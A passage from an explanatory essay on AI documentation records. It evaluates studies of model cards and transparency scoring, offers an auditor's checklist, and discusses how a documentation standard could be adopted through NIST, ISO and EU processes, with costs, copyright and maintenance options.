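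Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, so the software's scores may well contain mistakes. They also refer to 23 items throughout, while their table lists 36, so it isn't clear what the software scored. Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent with human researchers. On average, for each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and recognising this often took an expert. If nobody removes such material, the scores come out too high.

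Newer language models probably make fewer of these mistakes. An employer comparing twenty hiring tools could reasonably let software produce a shortlist if a person then read the entries that mattered for the final choice.

### Whether the entries are true

These studies measure what companies disclose, not whether it is correct. IBM scored 95 because it gave satisfactory answers on 95 indicators. The score doesn't show that IBM's model is good, or that anyone checked the answers against the company's internal files.

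An auditor can check accuracy by tracing a random sample of entries to the evidence behind them. If a tenth of the entries in the CV screener's record were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one wrong entry 96% of the time. The auditor should always check the selection counts and the definition of "selected", even if they aren't in the sample, because an error there would do far more harm than a misspelt address.

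For open models, Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest automating repeat tests. An AI agent would follow the card's instructions to install the model, run it on test data and compare the output with that expected from the card. They haven't built this yet. It would test a card better than counting its sections does, because a card with outdated instructions would fail no matter how many sections it had.

### Whether better cards attract more users

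So far, researchers have studied how people fill in the forms much more than whether the forms lead to better decisions. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) points out that the early studies of model cards mostly describe existing practice.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz looked for a link between a model card's quality and the model's popularity. They ranked the cards by how many words each shared with NIST's September 2025 outline, an earlier version of its templates, and compared the ranking with the number of downloads. The correlation was 0.31 in a sample of 16 models and 0.33 in a sample of 92, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the most popular models it was −0.04, effectively zero.

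The samples are small, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7 with 16 models and from about 0.1 to 0.5 with 92. Even a more precise estimate wouldn't show that good cards attract users, because a long card shares more words with any template, and developers of popular models have more reason to write long cards.

The word counts also look unreliable. According to the paper, 28 words from the outline, including "which", "available", "number" and "base", appear in none of the 1.58 million cards. This is not believable. Bajcsy and Keyrouz removed very common words from the cards before counting, but that could explain only the absence of "which", not that of "available". A fault in the processing is also a more likely reason for the absence of "reliability" than their suggestion that it is an open research problem. The correlations also rely on word counts, so the same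 fault may have affected them.

An experiment can provide better evidence than a correlation. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write. They then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

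Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches a week apart. In the second batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost exactly as much as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why only one batch showed an effect. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), leaves the experiment out of its abstract and describes the effect as "moderate", which seems generous when only one of the two batches showed a clear effect.

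Downloads are also a doubtful measure of success, because an honest card should sometimes discourage people from using a system. If an employer read the CV screener's selection rates and bought another product, the record would have worked even though the provider lost a sale.

### Whether records change what people decide

Winecoff and Bogen describe four ways documentation could improve how organisations manage AI. It could inform a system's users, help teams work together, prompt developers to think about ethics, and encourage better working habits. They also found common obstacles: staff get little time or reward for writing records, teams communicate poorly, people who notice an ethical problem often lack the power to act on it, and the forms don't fit into daily work.

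Some experimental evidence suggests that documentation prompts developers to think about ethics. In a study published in 2021, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with a deliberately problematic dataset. Eleven of them also had a datasheet, which they opened, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one. This is encouraging, but an engineer who notices a problem, such as too few women in a dataset, still needs a manager who will delay the release.

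Public scoring can also change what companies disclose. During the 2024 edition of the Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They published it in reports written for the Index, so the Index very likely prompted the disclosures. But the effect depends on companies' cooperation. A year later, one of the companies that declined to take part said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

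None of this shows that records lead employers to buy fairer hiring tools, help regulators find more violations or get applicants better treatment. Researchers could test the claim about employers fairly cheaply by asking people who buy software for personnel departments to choose between three screening tools, one of which is clearly better for the job. Half the buyers, picked at random, would get full records and the other half would get sales brochures. If 50% of the buyers with brochures and 70% of those with records chose the best tool, a trial with a little over 90 buyers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same trial could compare a two-page record with a forty-page one, which would help settle how much detail a standard should require.

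Governments can require records before such a trial is run. An auditor can't check a test that nobody wrote down, which is reason enough to document the main facts. But this only justifies fields that someone will check or use. Each additional field takes developers' time, so its supporters should be able to name the reader who needs it.

### A checklist

An employer or auditor could use these steps to judge the CV screener's record:

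1. Find the record for the exact version in use, and open it to make sure that it isn't empty.
2. Write down the questions you need to answer before reading, then count how many the record answers. Don't count sections.
3. Look for a weakness or a disappointing result. A record without one is probably incomplete.
4. For each risk, look for what the provider did about it.
5. Check that every empty field has a reason.
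6. Redo the arithmetic. For example, 21 of 150 should appear as 14%.
7. Trace the most important figures, and a random sample of the others, back to the evidence.
8. Have someone outside the company repeat at least one test.
9. Give the record to a recruiter and ask a practical question, such as whether the screener is suitable for hiring nurses. Note whether the answer is right and how long it took.
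10. After a year, ask which decisions the record has changed. If nobody can name one, shorten or redesign it.

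## Getting a standard adopted and maintained

A record can pass every step of that checklist and still be unreadable to other companies' software. To be readable, it needs a format that many organisations have agreed on and a regulator accepts. Of the texts on AI documentation, the NIST draft has one of the clearest plans for establishing such a format.

### From the NIST draft to an ISO standard

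NIST started its Zero Drafts project in March 2025. In his slides for *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz gives two reasons that people had kept bringing up. Some AI standards were needed urgently, and writing them took a wider range of experts than standards committees usually attract. NIST therefore collects comments from anyone who wants to send them, writes a detailed draft and hands it over, so that the formal process starts from an advanced text. For the documentation draft, the remaining steps are these:

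1. NIST revises the text. Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST described the next version as "possibly final", but it had not announced one by early December.
2. INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards, decides whether to propose the text as a new project.
3. The proposal goes to SC 42, the AI committee shared by ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. Its member countries vote on whether to take the project on, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
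4. The experts rewrite the text, and the member countries comment and vote. The main vote passes if two-thirds of the participating countries approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard and normally review it every five years.

ISO allows a project up to three years, so the standard could appear as late as 2030. It might also look quite different by then. Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" and don't expect the agency to maintain the text after handing it over. Use of the standard would be voluntary, so "shall" would only mean that a company has to do what follows if it wants to claim conformity.

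SC 42 published a related standard, ISO/IEC 12792, in 2025. It is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. It covers whole systems, which NIST left out, and explains what each type of information means and who might want it. But it does not provide a schema, so two companies could both use it to decide what to write about the CV screener and still be unable to import each other's files. The two texts would fit together well if SC 42 took its definitions from the taxonomy and its templates from NIST, rather than publishing two sets of terms.

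### Presumption of conformity

The EU has a faster way to give a standard legal weight. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards that support particular parts of a law. For the AI Act, their joint committee JTC 21 drafts them. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again at the end. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

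From that day, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means an authority must assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless the authority has evidence that it does not. The presumption does not apply to other requirements. If the CV screener's provider followed a standard on logging, an authority could still question how it had tested for bias.

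EN 18286 is the furthest along of the AI Act standards. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk systems. Older documents call it prEN 18286 because drafts have the prefix "prEN". Its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. By comparison, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) only went out for enquiry in May.

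In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the delayed standards. Under the decision, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote on a draft if its enquiry is positive and leave any comments for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary, and it should be, because a standard could be published with mistakes that reviewers have already found. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote.

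None of this will necessarily produce a shared record format. The Commission's original 2023 request listed ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging and cybersecurity, but not the technical documentation that Annex IV requires. Larger providers could therefore have a full set of harmonised standards and still have to design their own Annex IV documents.

An ISO documentation standard wouldn't automatically fill this gap either. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, came out in December 2023. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found it not fully aligned with the AI Act, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. A documentation standard based on the NIST draft might be easier to adopt, since Europe could use it as a core and add an EU profile. But CEN and CENELEC would still have to adopt it, and the Commission would have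 to accept it.

### Paid standards and the right to read them

ISO and the national standards bodies sell most of their texts and rely on the sales for part of their income. Even the draft of EN 18286 was for sale, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026) shows. The price of one copy is a small expense for a bank, but more of an obstacle for a rejected applicant who wants to know what a field means, or for a volunteer who writes free software and would also need permission to include the definitions.

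For a documentation schema to be open in practice, anyone should be able to read the definitions without paying, copy the field names and the schema file into software, and use them without owing patent royalties. ISO can also publish such a standard. It adopted an earlier version of SPDX, and the Linux Foundation still publishes the specification for free. The NIST draft is also free, but ISO could change the text and charge for its own version, which would leave the free draft out of date.

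EU courts have dealt with this problem in two main cases. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four toy safety standards, and it refused, citing copyright. In March 2024, the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them.

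The ruling should let anyone request EN 18286 from the Commission now that the Official Journal refers to it. But the court didn't abolish copyright in standards, so it's unclear whether people who may read the text may also reprint it or build it into software. The ruling also doesn't cover ISO standards that have no role in EU law. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in late 2024 for releasing European standards that contain their material. Anyone who wants a free schema would do better to settle the licence before giving ISO the text than to rely on a court afterwards.

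### Slow standards and large companies

One objection to standards for AI records is that they lag behind the technology and may lock in poor designs. Wasi and colleagues reply that companies aren't agile without a standard either, because developers have to adapt the same system to each jurisdiction's rules. They also want standards split into modules with version numbers, so that one part can change without the rest.

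AI standards have lagged behind both products and regulation. Schlenoff, a robotics standards specialist, said in a 2026 keynote that there were no consensus standards for AI agents yet, although companies had been selling agents for more than a year. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards weren't ready. NIST took 16 months from announcing its project to publishing a first full draft on documentation.

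Some fields in a record will need updating more often than others. Records will still need a product's name, its version and the number of women tested when a new kind of model comes out, but a list of recommended safety tests could be obsolete in a year. ISO could define the stable fields in the standard itself and leave the changing ones to a maintenance agency, an organisation that updates part of a standard on ISO's behalf. The financial company SIX does this for currency codes, which anyone can download free, so the standard doesn't need a new edition each time a country changes its currency.

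The second objection is that formal schemas and audits favour large firms. Wasi and colleagues answer that incompatible rules already hurt small companies more, and that one reusable record would replace many separate ones. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports a related point from NIST that ready-made templates help organisations without the resources to write their own.

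A 2021 study led by the think tank CEPS for the European Commission estimated that a product that cost €170,000 to develop would have compliance costs of about €29,000, including about €4,400 for documentation and record-keeping. Setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. These forecasts predate the final AI Act, but they give an idea of the proportions. They are more useful than the claim by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues that regulatory technology has cut compliance costs by 40–70%, which comes from another publication and is not based on their own measurement of the costs of AI records. Wasi and colleagues give no cost figures.

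If the CV screener's provider had to write a €4,400 record for each of its three markets, it would spend €13,200. If half of the content were the same everywhere, it could write that half once for €2,200 and the three local halves for €6,600, cutting the total by a third to €8,800. That saving is worthwhile but far smaller than the cost of a quality management system, which a shared schema would hardly reduce.

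A company that sells in only one jurisdiction would save nothing from a shared format and would still have to learn it. That work is a heavier burden for a provider with ten customers than for one with a thousand, and the savings go to companies that sell across borders, many of them large. But a small company that wants to start exporting also benefits, since it probably has no lawyers abroad. Nobody seems to have measured whether a standard helps small companies more than it burdens them. Free software that fills in the schema would help small providers more than most exemptions, because it reduces their work without reducing the information readers get.

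### GDPR and ISO 27001

Wasi and colleagues cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a precedent. They argue that it changed practice around the world because technical standards, above all ISO 27001 for managing information security, turned its principles into routine procedures.

This gives ISO 27001 too much credit. The standard is more than a decade older than the GDPR, which doesn't require it, and a certificate doesn't prove compliance with the law. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so those companies had a reason to comply whether or not they used the standard. Some of the matches Wasi and colleagues draw are also loose. For example, they pair the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible with a part of ISO 27001 about acquiring and developing systems securely, but a company could protect its data well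 and still collect too much.

They also acknowledge that ISO 27001 covers how an organisation works, while an AI record has to describe how a product behaves, which can change with new inputs. EN 18286 is closer to ISO 27001 than any record format is. ISO 27001 certification doesn't give two companies files that software can compare, so the precedent shows at most that a law and a management standard can support each other.

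Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how the GDPR affected the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU and tended to drop the smaller ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018. The GDPR is a law with heavy fines rather than a shared format, but the study suggests that customers may prefer well-known suppliers when they are unsure what compliance requires.

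### Car safety ratings

Crash ratings are a better precedent for standardised measures. Europe's Euro NCAP programme published its first results in 1997. Carmakers complained that the criteria were too strict for any car to get four stars, but a Volvo got four stars within months. The law didn't require these ratings, but manufacturers competed for them because buyers could compare them.

Carmakers also competed in ways that the testers hadn't intended. In 2012, a US insurance industry institute introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later, it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. Only one protected the passenger well enough to earn a good rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. An AI provider could similarly improve a system only on what a published benchmark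 measures.

The larger problem with this analogy is that employers have less to gain from the rating than car buyers do. People who buy a car usually ride in it, so they have a strong reason to care about its safety rating. An employer who buys the CV screener may care about discrimination claims and about missing good candidates, but has much less at stake than the 150 women in the test. Ratings might sell safer cars without a law, but fairer hiring tools probably need a law or a large customer to create demand.

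Crash testers can also buy a car from a dealer, and its structure stays the same for years. AI testers may need the provider's permission to get a full copy of a system, which the provider can change every month.

### Laws, purchasing rules and website defaults

The most direct route to adoption is a law that requires the format. The EU is doing this with digital product passports, which are machine-readable records of details such as a product's materials and how to repair it. The European Commission (2026) published references to standards for these passports in July, including one for exchanging the data. Large batteries will need a passport from February 2027. The Commission asked for standards for exchanging the records as well as managing them, and it could do the same for Annex IV. The passports are too new to show whether this approach works. If a mandated format is bad, everyone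 has to use it until legislators or officials change it.

Governments can also require a format only from their own suppliers. FedRAMP's experience with OSCAL shows that this can fail when the format is complicated and officials keep accepting prose. Accessibility is a more encouraging case. US federal agencies must buy technology that disabled people can use, and suppliers commonly describe their products on a free form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template. Its international edition covers the US rules, the European standard and the web accessibility guidelines that both rely on. That edition is close to a common core with two local profiles, and it spread without a treaty. But suppliers fill in the form themselves, and a buyer who can't test the product has to trust them.

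Wasi and colleagues favour this route for AI records, arguing that a minimal schema can start with public purchasers and move to ISO and IEC later, without worldwide agreement. A city that bought the CV screener could require the provider, in the contract, to supply selection counts in an agreed format. The provider would then have the file ready for its private customers too.

The easiest way to spread a standard is through the websites that host datasets and models. Hugging Face generates Croissant files for many of its datasets automatically, so the people who upload the data don't have to learn the format. This works well for facts that a computer can read from the files, such as their names and sizes, but a person has to supply information such as which jobs a hiring screener suits. It also misses products that nobody uploads, including most commercial hiring software.

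These routes work best in sequence, starting with hosting sites and software tools, which can fill in the mechanical fields now. Public buyers can then add a few facts that need human work, such as selection counts, and find out which ones suppliers misunderstand. Legislators would take less risk by requiring the format after such a trial. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) reports that companies at a meeting with NIST similarly asked for trials outside the technology sector and example records in plain language.

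### Paying for the schema and deciding on changes

Somebody has to correct the schema, answer questions and publish new versions for as long as people use it. With NIST planning to step back, there are a few candidates:

| Maintainer | Main source of money | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Membership fees and sales | Recognition in many countries | Slow changes; often a paid text |
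| Industry consortium | Member companies | Fast changes; usually a free text | The largest members may dominate |
| Public body, such as the European Commission | Taxes | Free text; a public mandate | Other governments may not trust it |
| Foundation like the one behind the LEI | Fees for each code | Steady income from users | Needs many users before it can pay for itself |

Maintaining the schema needn't cost much. Suppose it took ten staff at €150,000 each, or €1.5 million a year. If providers registered 50,000 products, €30 per product would cover it. Test data and audits would cost far more, so the national AI offices in Buckley and colleagues' plan would need separate budgets for them. In the first years, before many providers have registered, governments or companies would have to pay for the schema as well.

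Whoever pays for a standard will want a say in its contents. The BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, asked NIST for different levels of documentation for different readers and more protection for proprietary information. These requests are reasonable, but rejected job applicants have no trade group to make requests for them. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), so groups with the time and money can take part. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission in November 2026 to be more open about how these standards are made.

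A foundation that publishes its texts for free seems the best body to maintain the schema, with ISO periodically approving the stable core. Governments should hold the majority of votes on which facts belong in the core, because they will require those facts. Engineers can decide on file syntax and corrections. The foundation should publish objections and its answers to them, and pay the expenses of groups that represent applicants, patients and others whom AI systems affect.

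It also has to keep old versions available. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. A record the CV screener's provider writes in 2028 may therefore have to be readable in 2038, when the schema has changed many times and the company that wrote the software may no longer exist.
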